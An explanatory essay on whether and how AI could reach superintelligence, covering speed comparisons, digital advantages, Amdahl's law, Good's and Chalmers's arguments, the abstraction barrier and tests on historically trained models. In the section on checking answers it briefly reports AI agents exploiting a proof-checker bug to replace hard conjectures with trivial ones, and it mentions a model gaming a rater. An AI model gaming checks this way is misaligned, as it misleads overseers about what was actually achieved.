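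Bostrom thinks the forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly but can all do the same things indirectly, because each could eventually create the others. A fast mind, for instance, could spend centuries of its own time studying how to build a better one.

### Are processors ten million times faster than brains?

Much of Bostrom's confidence that machines can far surpass people rests on hardware. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second (200 Hz), while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second (2 GHz), ten million times the rate. By his figures, electronic components could also communicate about two million times faster than neurons.

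These numbers show that brains are nowhere near the physical limits on switching and signalling, but it doesn't follow that a computer thinks ten million times faster than a person. A tick is only one small step in a calculation, and a brain runs billions of neurons at once. Suppose a very simple processor does one operation per tick and imitates a billion neurons, each of which needs one operation per update. One round of updates takes half a second. A real neuron can fire again after 5 milliseconds, so the processor is a hundred times slower than the brain despite its much faster clock. Real chips do many operations per tick, but imitating a neuron probably takes many operations too.

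Comparisons of brains and computers tend to count the work done per second. A report from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, whose author consulted more than 30 experts, considers four ways of estimating the brain's computing power in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic on numbers with decimals). AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* instead looks at how quickly a system moves information internally. Under several assumptions, it puts the brain at 18 to 640 trillion steps of communication per second, up to about ten times more than the supercomputers of the time.

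A person as a whole also processes information much more slowly than their parts do. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate human information throughput at about 10 bits per second, enough to pick one of 1,024 options every second, although the senses gather about a billion bits per second. They say nobody has explained this gap. Until someone explains it, the speed of a mind's components is a poor guide to how fast the mind will work.

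Some forecasts from the AI industry use much smaller multiples. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, assumes that a future model could take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may slow the model down.

### Six advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve. AI systems already have some of them.

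Input and output speed is the easiest advantage to observe, since today's language models can already take in several books in seconds. A system with this ability could read everything published on a rare disease within seconds of a patient's arrival. In the physical world, the advantage depends on sensors and machinery, and a robot arm does not move faster because its controller reads quickly.

Narrow bandwidth may also have helped humans. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by N. Lawrence that because humans can exchange so little information, they had to develop deep models of the world and of one another to plan and communicate. A machine without that limit might never need to. The counterargument is that models trained on human writing seem to pick up human concepts from it, though it is unclear whether that is enough.

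More computing power can also speed up a system's processing, either by running each step faster or by following many lines of reasoning at once. An engineer might compare three bridge designs in a month, while a fast system could compare thousands overnight. Current models have part of this advantage, since they often do better when they use more computation on a question, but the improvement levels off fairly soon.

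People can hold only a few things in working memory at a time, so a large project needs notes, meetings and people whose job is to keep track of decisions. A system with enough working memory could check a change to one part of an aircraft against every other part. Today's models have memorised large parts of the internet, far more than any person could, but they still have trouble with very long tasks. A model also generally stops learning when its training ends, so it can lose track of the aircraft it is working on despite knowing a great deal about aircraft in general.

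Digital minds do not depend on particular hardware. A system could move to a newer or more efficient computer, perhaps while running, and could outlast every machine it had run on. Its operators could switch it off for a long space flight and restart it on arrival. Current models largely have this advantage because they consist of code and stored numbers, though the largest need very powerful computers.

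Exact copying would remove the need to train each expert separately. Every surgeon needs many years of training, but once one digital system has a skill, its owner can copy the skill along with everything the system remembers, and can restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. Existing AI systems can already be copied this way, and the number of copies depends on the supply of computers. However, identical copies have the same blind spots, so they could all miss the same fault. Human groups benefit from the differences between their members, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far giving copies different instructions could provide the same benefit.

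The sixth advantage is shared learning. If one medical system encountered a rare complication, others could learn from the record of the case, or systems of the same design could combine the numerical adjustments each makes as it learns. Developers already use such methods in training. After release, however, a typical model's internal numbers stay fixed, so what one copy works out reaches the others only if someone stores it or trains a new version.

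Records can also mislead. A recording might show a doctor prescribing a drug but not the patient's remark that prompted it, and a system that learned from the recording could copy the prescription without learning the reason for it.

These advantages multiply a system's mistakes as well as its abilities. Brains may keep an advantage in energy use, since analogue computation could in principle need less energy than digital computation.

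### What 10,000 copies of a researcher could do

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a digital researcher as good as a human expert, each at ten times human speed. In one year the copies do 10,000 × 10 = 100,000 researcher-years of work, which equals the smallest human total in Google DeepMind's threshold for ASI.

How much sooner a superintelligence could finish a project depends on how much of the work it can speed up. Suppose a project takes a human team ten years, with eight spent thinking, writing and calculating, and two spent waiting for cells to grow in a laboratory. Nobody can shorten the waiting, so the project would still take at least two years.

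| Speed of the thinking | Thinking | Waiting | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 8 years | 2 years | 10 years | 1 |
| 10 times human | 0.8 years | 2 years | 2.8 years | 3.6 |
| 100 times human | 0.08 years | 2 years | 2.08 years | 4.8 |
| Instant | 0 | 2 years | 2 years | 5 |

The project cannot finish more than five times faster, however clever or numerous the copies are. In general, if a fraction *w* of the time is unavoidable waiting, the maximum speed-up is 1/*w*. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

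The limit applies to each project separately. With enough laboratories, the 10,000 copies could run hundreds of projects in parallel and deliver hundreds of results after two years. A patient waiting for one drug would get it at most five times faster, but medicine as a whole might gain far more.

The example also assumes that the waiting is fixed. Amodei agrees that experiments take time and that many must be done in sequence, but he expects intelligence to remove some of the delay. For example, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. If better methods removed half the waiting in the example, the greatest possible speed-up would rise from five times to ten times.

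He guesses that with many more talented researchers, biology's most important discoveries, such as new ways to measure or edit cells, could come at least ten times as often. His reasons are that a small number of people make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and that many of the discoveries could have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. This is suggestive, but he picked successes in hindsight, and some of the delay may have come from a lack of tools or data that would have held back cleverer people too.

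In 2009, Bostrom described human brain power as "arguably" the chief factor limiting the development of civilisation. Amodei's example of particle physics suggests that data can be the limit instead. Physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, so extra intelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The main limit may differ from field to field.

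### How quickly different fields can check an answer

To surpass people in a field, a system has to find out when it is wrong, and how long that takes varies widely between fields.

| Field | What checks an answer | Rough time for one check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and programming | Proof checkers and test programs | Seconds to hours |
| Engineering | Simulations, then prototypes and long use | Hours to decades |
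| Experimental biology | Cells, animals and patients | Days to decades |
| Economics and politics | What happens after a decision | Months to decades, often with no clear comparison |
| Ethics and art | No test that all experts accept | No fixed end |

In mathematics, a researcher can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and software then checks every step. A programmer can run thousands of tests on new code within minutes. An AI system can therefore make a huge number of attempts and keep the ones that work, which may help explain why many of AI's most striking recent results are in mathematics.

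Even these checks can fail. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and many others adopted the trick. Some agents objected and eventually staged a boycott. A quick check is useful only insofar as it measures what people want, so a program that passes every test may still be useless to its customers.

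Engineers can try out many ideas in a simulation, but a simulation contains only the effects its designers thought to include. A prototype takes months to build, and nobody can know for certain that a new kind of concrete lasts fifty years until fifty years have passed. Biologists have less reliable simulations and spend more time waiting. Amodei says that many experiments on cells take days or weeks, while those on animals take months or more and those on people take years or even decades. The results are also often noisy, since thousands of other processes in the body can hide the one a researcher wants to see.

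Economists usually cannot repeat an experiment. If a government cuts a tax and employment rises, the cause may be the tax cut, a fall in oil prices or a good harvest, and there is no second copy of the country where the tax stayed the same. People also change their behaviour when they hear a forecast. A superintelligence could analyse old data much better than any economist and might find comparisons that everyone had overlooked, but it would still have only one history to study. Political plans also need consent, and voters can reject even the best plan for a pension system.

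In ethics and art, experts disagree about what a good answer would be. Even if a system could explain every moral argument and spot more contradictions than any philosopher, two philosophers who start from different principles could disagree on whether its conclusion was right, and waiting a decade would not settle the question.

Genewein and colleagues make a similar distinction for creative work. People judge a scientific theory largely by its predictions, whereas a painting's value depends on artists, audiences, critics and institutions, and sometimes emerges only much later. They conclude that a system would need a deep understanding of human culture, as well as great ability, to transform art. A system could write novels that outsell all others or win every prize, but whether it had surpassed human novelists would depend on who was judging.

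### Why "every discipline" asks more than "most tasks"

Amodei defines "powerful AI", which he also calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in *most* relevant fields. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay about risks, repeats this definition. An ASI would have to be that capable in virtually all fields, and the last few are likely to be the hardest, because they include those where mistakes take longest to come to light. A system that can correct itself a million times a day in programming but only once a decade in pension policy will probably become superhuman at programming much earlier. It would meet the "most tasks" standard well before it mastered the slow fields.

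A discipline is also more than a collection of tasks. A biologist has to choose a question worth several years of work, notice when an instrument has gone wrong, and give up a favourite theory at the right moment. Small failure rates compound over such a project. A system that succeeds at each stage 95% of the time, and never repairs a mistake, completes only about 36% of projects with 20 independent stages. Such a system could do very well on a test of separate biology tasks and still be an unreliable biologist. People make mistakes at each stage too, but they often notice and go back to fix them, so a system would need that skill as well as a high success rate at each stage.

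People would also need a way to tell that the system is better than human experts. Experts can grade its work while it is less capable than they are, but once it surpasses them, they may not understand its answers or may take too long to check them. Chess programs can be tested by having them play one another, because the winner is clear, but history has no equivalent contest.

Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and say that nobody knows how to build a practical benchmark for general superhuman ability. Without reliable feedback, attempts to improve a system could stall or make it worse. They also point out that people who gave an ASI only mundane tasks would not recognise it as superintelligent.

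### The limits on any superintelligence

Even a system that surpassed people in every discipline could not do everything. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply to it:

- Physics: no signal travels faster than light, and erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Other laws limit how fast matter can compute and how much information fits into a given space.
- Real time: nobody can simulate the weather, a living body or a society exactly enough to replace observation in every case, so some experiments take as long as they take.
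- Manipulation of matter: building things uses time, energy and materials, and some arrangements that are logically possible are physically impossible.
- Missing information: measurements are never perfectly exact, and no amount of thought can recover a fact that the evidence leaves open. Even AIXI, the theoretical ideal, has to learn from observations.
- Computational complexity: for some problems, the work needed for an exact answer appears to grow so quickly with the size of the problem that no computer could finish.
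- Logic: no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Any consistent set of mathematical rules that covers ordinary arithmetic also leaves some true statements without a proof.

Missing information limits prediction most clearly in chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. Amodei expects that even an incredibly powerful AI could predict such systems only slightly further ahead than people and computers do now.

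These limits rule out omnipotence, but they are much weaker evidence against any particular achievement, because most of them concern perfect answers or the hardest cases, and people are usually content with less. Playing provably perfect chess would require searching a game tree too vast for any computer. Chess programs still play far better than any human, because they use shortcuts that find strong moves with a tiny fraction of that work.

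To show that a superintelligence could not do something, a researcher would have to prove that the task is hard and that no good approximation exists. Genewein and colleagues say that few such proofs exist. For many problems, the only way to learn how well an approximation works may be to find it and run it.

To cure ageing, for example, a treatment would only have to repair or prevent enough damage to keep people healthy, which wouldn't require predicting every molecule in the body. None of the six limits obviously rules out such a treatment, but that doesn't guarantee that one exists or that anyone could find it.

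The limits do affect how soon people could be sure. Directly proving that a drug adds thirty years of healthy life would take about thirty years, whoever designed it. Researchers could know sooner only if they found an early sign in the body that reliably predicted the result.

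## If machines reach human level, must superintelligence follow?

Physics and logic allow machines to be far more capable than humans, but machines may never become so. I. J. Good and the philosopher David Chalmers both argued that they would, because machines could take over the work of designing better machines. A simpler argument is that it would be odd for progress to stop at human ability.

### Good's argument, step by step

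Good's argument of 1965 has four steps:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, and the result is an intelligence explosion.

Step 1 already assumes a machine far more intelligent than any human. The argument therefore doesn't apply to a machine that merely matches a competent engineer, though people often cite it as a reason to expect superintelligence after AGI. Good's remarks from 1959 are more relevant to AGI because they require only a machine that is skilled enough at designing its successor.

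Step 2 is true, but design is only part of the work. Someone who designs a better chip still needs a factory to make it. Even very fast digital researchers would have to wait for experiments, as Genewein and colleagues note. This would slow the process without necessarily stopping it.

In step 3, Good compares the machine with any one person, "however clever". But thousands of people design a modern AI system, using tools that thousands of others made. A machine could be a better engineer than any one of them and still be worse than all of them together. Its owner might make up for this by running many copies, if the copies work well as a team.

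Step 4 does not rule out Turing's subcritical case, in which the gains shrink and never add up to much. Chalmers tried to close this gap.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument so that it starts at human level. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

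1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers refused to define any of the three terms. The published paper does define them. The comparison with a mouse is vivid but gives no way to measure a machine's progress.

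Chalmers offered two main reasons to believe premise 1. One is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years and enormous numbers of animals, and it may also have been very lucky. Any creature able to think about the question will find that evolution produced intelligence on its planet, even if it failed on a billion others.

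His other reason is that the brain is a machine. If engineers could emulate it closely enough on a computer, neuron by neuron if necessary, the emulation would be as intelligent as the original. One objection is that a computer could not imitate everything that matters in a brain. The physicist Roger Penrose, for instance, has proposed that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer can simulate. Most scientists do not accept this. They see the obstacles to emulation as practical, such as the difficulty of scanning a brain in enough detail.

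### Can the method that reaches human level go further?

Premise 2 depends on how people reach human-level AI. Chalmers argued that they would probably use an "extendible" method, one they can readily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible. It creates human-level intelligence, but as Chalmers noted, parents cannot produce a genius by getting better at it.

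Emulating a brain may not be extendible either. A perfect copy is exactly as clever as the original. Engineers could run it faster, but to make it cleverer they would need to understand how the brain works, which copying alone does not teach them. Emulation therefore offers some of the weakest support for premise 2, though it gives perhaps the firmest support for premise 1.

Methods that rely on learning look more extendible. So far, developers have made AI systems more capable by using larger models, more data and more computing power, along with many changes to the training process. But a method can work well up to human level and then stop producing improvements. If the last improvements come from imitating experts, for example, the method may add little once the system matches them. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the present approach needs further ingredients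 even to reach AGI, and nobody knows how extendible those ingredients will be.

### Does each machine improve on the last by as much?

Chalmers supported premise 3 with the proportionality thesis, which states that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first machine beyond human level is 10% more intelligent than its designers. If the thesis is true, the machine is also about 10% better at design, so it can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and the successor can do the same.

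If the gains shrink, the outcome changes completely. In the table, the designers' intelligence counts as 1.

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 50 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 117 |
| 10%, then 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the generation's number) | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| 10%, then half the previous gain each time | 1.21 | 1.21 |

Only the first row leads to anything like superintelligence. The second has no upper limit, but reaching twice the designers' intelligence takes more than 600 generations. The third levels off at about 21% above the designers. In all three cases every machine designs a better machine, as Good said it would.

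The numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has a unit in which one mind is 10% more intelligent than another. We also can't work out which row is right from the idea of intelligence alone. Chalmers recognised that denying the thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist his conclusion. He was mildly disappointed, when he later replied to 26 commentaries on the paper, that none of them had concentrated on it.

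### What counts as a defeater?

Every line of the argument includes the phrase "absent defeaters", which may seem to make it impossible to refute. If superintelligence never arrives, Chalmers could always say that something prevented it.

He defines a defeater more narrowly, as something that stops people or machines from using an ability they already have to create intelligent systems. Nuclear war or a lack of resources would be defeaters. People might also lose interest in building better machines or act to prevent it, and the machines might not want successors. By contrast, if a human-level system could not work out how to build a better one, that would count against the premises.

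In one of the more sceptical responses, Prinz (2013) thought the most serious problem was that human life may end long before anyone creates the singularity. Chalmers had already allowed for defeaters of this kind, so the objection bears on whether superintelligence will happen but does not challenge the premises.

Preventing superintelligence has become easier to imagine since 2010. Genewein and colleagues describe how a serious accident or a public backlash could lead governments to cap AI's abilities even if further progress were technically possible and affordable. They also think economic and military competition might override such a cap. Whether governments would impose a cap and keep it is a political question that cannot be answered from premises about intelligence.

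### No natural stopping point

The simpler argument, which does not need machines that design machines, is that human intelligence evolved under biological constraints, such as the energy a body can spare for thinking and the size of head a mother can give birth to. A data centre has neither constraint, so it would be a strange coincidence if the best mind anyone could build were about as good as the one evolution happened to produce. Bostrom has suggested that humans may be close to the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation, because people started one almost as soon as they were able to.

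Chess and Go seem to bear this out, since programs reached the level of the best players and carried on improving. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind that learns chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, shows how this can happen without human examples:

1. A neural network looks at a position and guesses which moves are good and who is likely to win.
2. The program uses those guesses to search ahead through possible continuations, which usually gives it a better move than the network's first guess.
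3. It plays whole games against itself in this way and records who won.
4. It trains the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the results of the games.
5. It starts again with the improved network, which makes the next search better too.

No part of this loop depends on how well humans play, so there is no reason for it to slow down at the human level.

Games are an unusually favourable case, though. Their rules are short and exact, so a computer can simulate a game perfectly and determine the winner without human judgment. AlphaZero could therefore play millions of games and learn something reliable from each. A program that invented millions of treatments for back pain would have no comparable way to find out which ones worked. It could use another model to rate them, but it might then learn to produce treatments that get high ratings without relieving pain.

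Some tasks also have a ceiling on performance. Any careful child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can play it better. Real work includes tasks like this, which a machine can do faster or more cheaply than people but not better. The scope for superintelligence depends on how many important tasks could be done much better than people do them. There seems to be plenty of room for improvement in medicine, engineering and science, where experts often fail.

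Genewein and colleagues consider it unlikely that AI will level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems. They expect diminishing returns, or limits on the growth of computing power, to determine where progress stops. This is a reason to doubt that human level is a special barrier, but AI could still level off slightly above it for an unrelated reason, such as the cost of electricity.

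### Is there one quantity to increase?

All these arguments seem to treat intelligence as a single quantity, like height, that a machine can keep gaining. Psychologists can give a person a single score partly because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Machines' abilities are uneven and do not follow this pattern, so a machine that is "more intelligent" may simply be better at a few more things.

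Chalmers replied to this objection with an argument that does not need a single scale of intelligence. It has two conditions. The first is that there is some ability, most obviously skill at AI research, that lets a system build another system with even more of that ability. The second is that other abilities people care about, such as scientific reasoning, tend to rise along with it. If both conditions hold, those other abilities will rise too, whether or not anyone calls the result intelligence.

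The reply works, but it moves the uncertainty into the second condition. Suppose a laboratory uses AI to design systems that score higher on programming tests. Programming helps with AI research, so this loop could run for a long time. It might also improve the systems' medical judgement, or it might produce a system that programs extremely well but is still mediocre at medicine. The dispute over whether even human intelligence is general matters little here, because the argument needs only a set of abilities that improve together.

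### Does the intelligence lie in the mind or in the culture around it?

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, criticized the idea of a self-improving mind in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that a mind solves problems only as part of a larger system that also includes a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long. A person who grew up without language, books or teachers would solve few of the problems that an educated person finds easy, even with the same brain.

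If intelligence alone determined what people could achieve, he added, those with extremely high IQs should achieve far more than everyone else, but most of them lead fairly ordinary lives. On this view, civilisation, rather than any individual mind, has been improving itself for thousands of years, so a clever machine could not start an intelligence explosion alone, just as a clever person could not.

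Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a reply the same year. He argued that the brain matters a great deal, because a chimpanzee raised in a human home, with access to human culture, still does not learn physics. He also argued that brains that evolved for life on the savannah proved capable of sending people to the Moon, which suggests that some minds work well far outside their original environment. The difference between a genius and an average person is tiny next to the difference between either of them and a chimpanzee, so it is a poor guide to what a much better brain could do.

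Both are partly right. Genewein and colleagues give a good example for Chollet's side when they note that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive, even with all the relevant books. But Chollet's argument counts more against a single machine working in isolation than against AI in general. Language models learn from human texts, so they start with a large part of human culture. Many copies of a system could also build up their own culture by saving proofs, programs and notes for later copies to use. If culture explains most of humanity's progress, AI systems that pass on knowledge faster than people do could also progress faster.

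Chollet made his position more precise in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its experience and built-in knowledge, and introduced a set of visual puzzles to test it. That definition allows a machine to be compared with a person, which his 2017 essay had made seem nearly pointless. In 2025 he co-founded Ndea, a company that aims to build AGI. This is consistent with his rejection of an intelligence explosion, because he had originally argued against the runaway process, not human-level AI.

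### What if better minds get harder to design?

Even a designer that keeps improving can make slower progress if the problems get harder faster than it gets better. Researchers usually solve the easy problems first. Bloom and colleagues, cited by Genewein and colleagues, estimate that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, because each further doubling took more work and not because the researchers were getting worse.

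Genewein and colleagues reply that AI changes the supply of researchers, because the owner of a digital researcher can start 18 times as many copies as soon as enough computers are free. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and at that rate an 18-fold increase takes roughly 15 months. Part of that growth, however, comes from spending more on hardware. They estimate that cheaper hardware contributes a factor of 1.5 a year and better algorithms a factor of 3. Together, these two increase the supply of researchers at the same cost about 4.5 times a year, so an 18-fold increase takes nearly two years.

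This reply is strong for thinking but weaker for experiments, as they acknowledge, because extra researchers do not shorten the wait for results. In AI research, digital researchers and their experiments also compete for the same computers. Genewein and colleagues conclude that growing difficulty may slow progress only slightly, unless progress stops before AI systems become useful researchers. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is less confident that rapid growth could last.

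### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has proposed the "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that AI systems that learn mainly from the products of human thought may be unable to go beyond the concepts in them. Such a system could know every concept that people have written about and combine them at enormous speed, but it would be unable to form a new one by observing the world, as people once did with force and causality.

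On this view, recent progress on tests is a poor guide to the future. The tests consist of questions that people know how to ask and check, so a system can master them all without going beyond what humans already know, and its superhuman results would come from speed and memory alone.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment about a modern language model trained on as much text as today's models, but with no scientific knowledge from Newton's time or later. Its training text would not include calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They find it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

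That is surely right, but people in the same position could not have done it either. Getting from Newton to general relativity took more than two centuries, with telescopes, laboratories and years of argument. The model in the thought experiment has only old books. If it failed, that might be because it cannot form concepts, or just because it could not make observations. A fairer test would give it instruments, time and room to make mistakes.

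Lerchner's deeper reason for the barrier comes from *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), a paper about consciousness. It argues that nothing in physics makes a voltage in a chip a "1" or a "0". Somebody has to divide the continuous physical world into meaningful symbols, and only a being that has experiences can do this. If so, a computer manipulates symbols that others have made and cannot make its own.

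One can accept this account of consciousness without accepting the barrier. A weather model can predict rain without experiencing it, and a system without experiences might still find a useful new way to group its measurements. One can also reject the account itself. A response on the forum Less Wrong, *computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, praises some of the paper's concepts but calls it absurd to say that machine consciousness is impossible, arguing that there is nothing magical about biological brains. Chalmers's emulation argument supports the same objection, because an exact working copy of a physicist's brain, with eyes and a laboratory, should be able to form concepts as the physicist does.

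Other researchers have raised a similar worry without relying on the theory of consciousness. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) discusses the view that science is a kind of compression, a search for the shortest rule that accounts for the data. If science were only compression, a big enough model with enough data should be able to rediscover what scientists have found. The paper also discusses whether some discoveries instead change the range of possible explanations. Its example is Max Planck, who in 1900 faced a failure that classical physics could not explain. It also describes Zahavy's argument that language models use the language of physics without the bodily experience that gives the words their meaning.

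Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that one AI system generated in a single batch, many of them in a form that software can check. They show that models can do more than repeat what they have read. They are weaker evidence against the abstraction barrier, because many new theorems need no new concepts. AlphaZero is a better counterexample, since it learned to judge positions without studying human games, although it dealt only with a board and a few rules.

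The barrier might also not matter much. Even if no single system ever gets past human concepts, an owner could still run millions of copies of one at many times human speed, and Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that this would not amount to the step from AGI to ASI. Most of what large organisations do, such as designing aircraft or writing software, consists of using known ideas well.

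Their own definition makes the reply less secure. It covers *virtually all* tasks and gives the human experts ten years, which is sometimes long enough for a research field to come up with a new concept. A million copies that could not come up with new concepts would lose to the experts on problems that require them. The copies would be superhuman engineers and administrators, and perhaps superhuman mathematicians in established fields, but they would have to leave some of the most important science to people.

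If new concepts do require contact with the physical world, AI systems could get it through sensors, robots and experiments, but they could not progress much faster than the experiments allowed. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the growth of intelligence might then depend more on the pace of empirical science than on the supply of computers.

### Models that have read only old books

Since 2025, several groups have built language models like the one in the thought experiment to learn whether such a model can discover something that the writers of its training text did not know. The best-known test is Hassabis's, in which a model would have to arrive at general relativity from text written up to a cutoff date. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gives that date as 1911. This test is much easier than the pre-Newtonian one because,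 by 1911, Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces.

According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to forget the last century does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. To run the test, researchers therefore have to train a new model on old text, which is scarce and often badly scanned.

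The largest such model in early 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained it on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English text from before 1931. They tested a series of these models on Python, a programming language from the 1990s, giving each model a few example programs and 100 attempts at each new problem. The models did far worse than versions trained on the web, and every correct answer was a single line or a small change to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a function that shifts each letter five places forward and changed a plus sign to a minus sign to produce the function that shifts it back.

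That is far short of a scientific discovery. Still, the models' training data included nothing about digital computers, and their results improved slowly but steadily with size, so a larger model may do better.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model trained on 54 billion tokens of text written between 1700 and 1913. The paper compares it with other historical models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, where guessing scores about 25%.

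| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

The historical models are at a disadvantage because some questions use modern words or facts. Even so, we cannot learn much about the abstraction barrier from a model that barely beats guessing on school science, since it may fail to find general relativity simply because it is weak.

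Success would be hard to interpret for the opposite reason, since later knowledge leaks into the training text through wrongly dated documents, new introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues found that talkie knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany, both of which came well after 1930. Training a model to hold a conversation can add more modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues used a modern model to judge talkie's answers, and concede that this inevitably shaped its behaviour. Luo and colleagues were stricter, building the answers for this stage of training only from words in the historical passages and a short list of words such as "the". They still consider it difficult to remove every leak.

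An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much a model's apparent insight can depend on recognising a familiar story. Researchers gave a modern model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's theory of the aether, and asked which one was the reinterpretation. The pairs came from three historical episodes and two invented ones. The model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials when the names were visible, but did no better than chance when they were disguised. The exception was relativity, which it got right every time because it could recognise the formula whatever the symbols were called.

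Memory is probably not the whole explanation, because when the model could see the names it also got 83% on the invented episodes, which it cannot have read about. Ordinary words may carry hints that meaningless labels do not. But the test is small and uses one fairly modest model, so it is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

Invented worlds avoid the problem of leaks, because no book describes their laws. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) puts AI agents in simulated worlds with unusual forces and lets them run experiments to find the laws of motion. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends using both kinds of test. It notes that if AI could find simple theories in artificial worlds, or rediscover old ones, but found nothing comparable in the real world, the reason might be that physics has no simple theories left within reach of experiment.

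Nobody has yet run a clean version of Hassabis's test on a strong model. The abstraction barrier remains a hypothesis, neither confirmed nor refuted.

### Possible, likely or soon?

The arguments support conclusions of different strengths. If human ability is no natural stopping point, superintelligence is *possible*, but someone still has to find a way to build it. Chalmers's premises would make it *likely*, provided the method is extendible, the gains do not shrink too quickly and no defeater intervenes. The argument from many fast copies does not depend on the first two conditions, but the copies may form a superhuman organisation without any one of them being a superhuman mind.

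Doubts about separate premises also add up. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to human-level AI, an 80% chance to AI beyond the best humans once that exists, and a 60% chance to the final step to superintelligence. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 43%. So a person can think each premise is probably true and still think superintelligence will probably not come about in this way.

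None of the premises contains a date. In *The Singularity*, "before long" can mean within centuries and "soon after" within decades. If human-level AI arrived in 2200 and superintelligence in 2250, Chalmers's argument would have been correct.

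## By what routes could AGI develop into superintelligence?

Chalmers's argument depends on a method that people can keep improving, but he did not specify which one. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI: continuing to add computing power and data, finding new methods, combining many AGI-level agents into a collective, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

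### More computing power and data

The first route is to continue what has worked so far, which is training larger models on more data and letting the finished models do more computation on each question. Performance has often followed a power law, in which every tenfold increase in computing power removes about the same percentage of the remaining errors. At a hypothetical 20%, ten such increases would leave about 11% of the original errors.

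Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast computing power grows from three trends:

- **Hardware:** a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, a trend that has lasted six decades.
- **Investment:** spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for the last decade.
- **Algorithms:** better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year, which has the same effect as tripling the hardware.

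Multiplying the three gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10, as the yearly growth factor for effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion, so there could be ten billion copies for every AI system running today. Without the rounding, the ten-year multiple would be about 32 billion.

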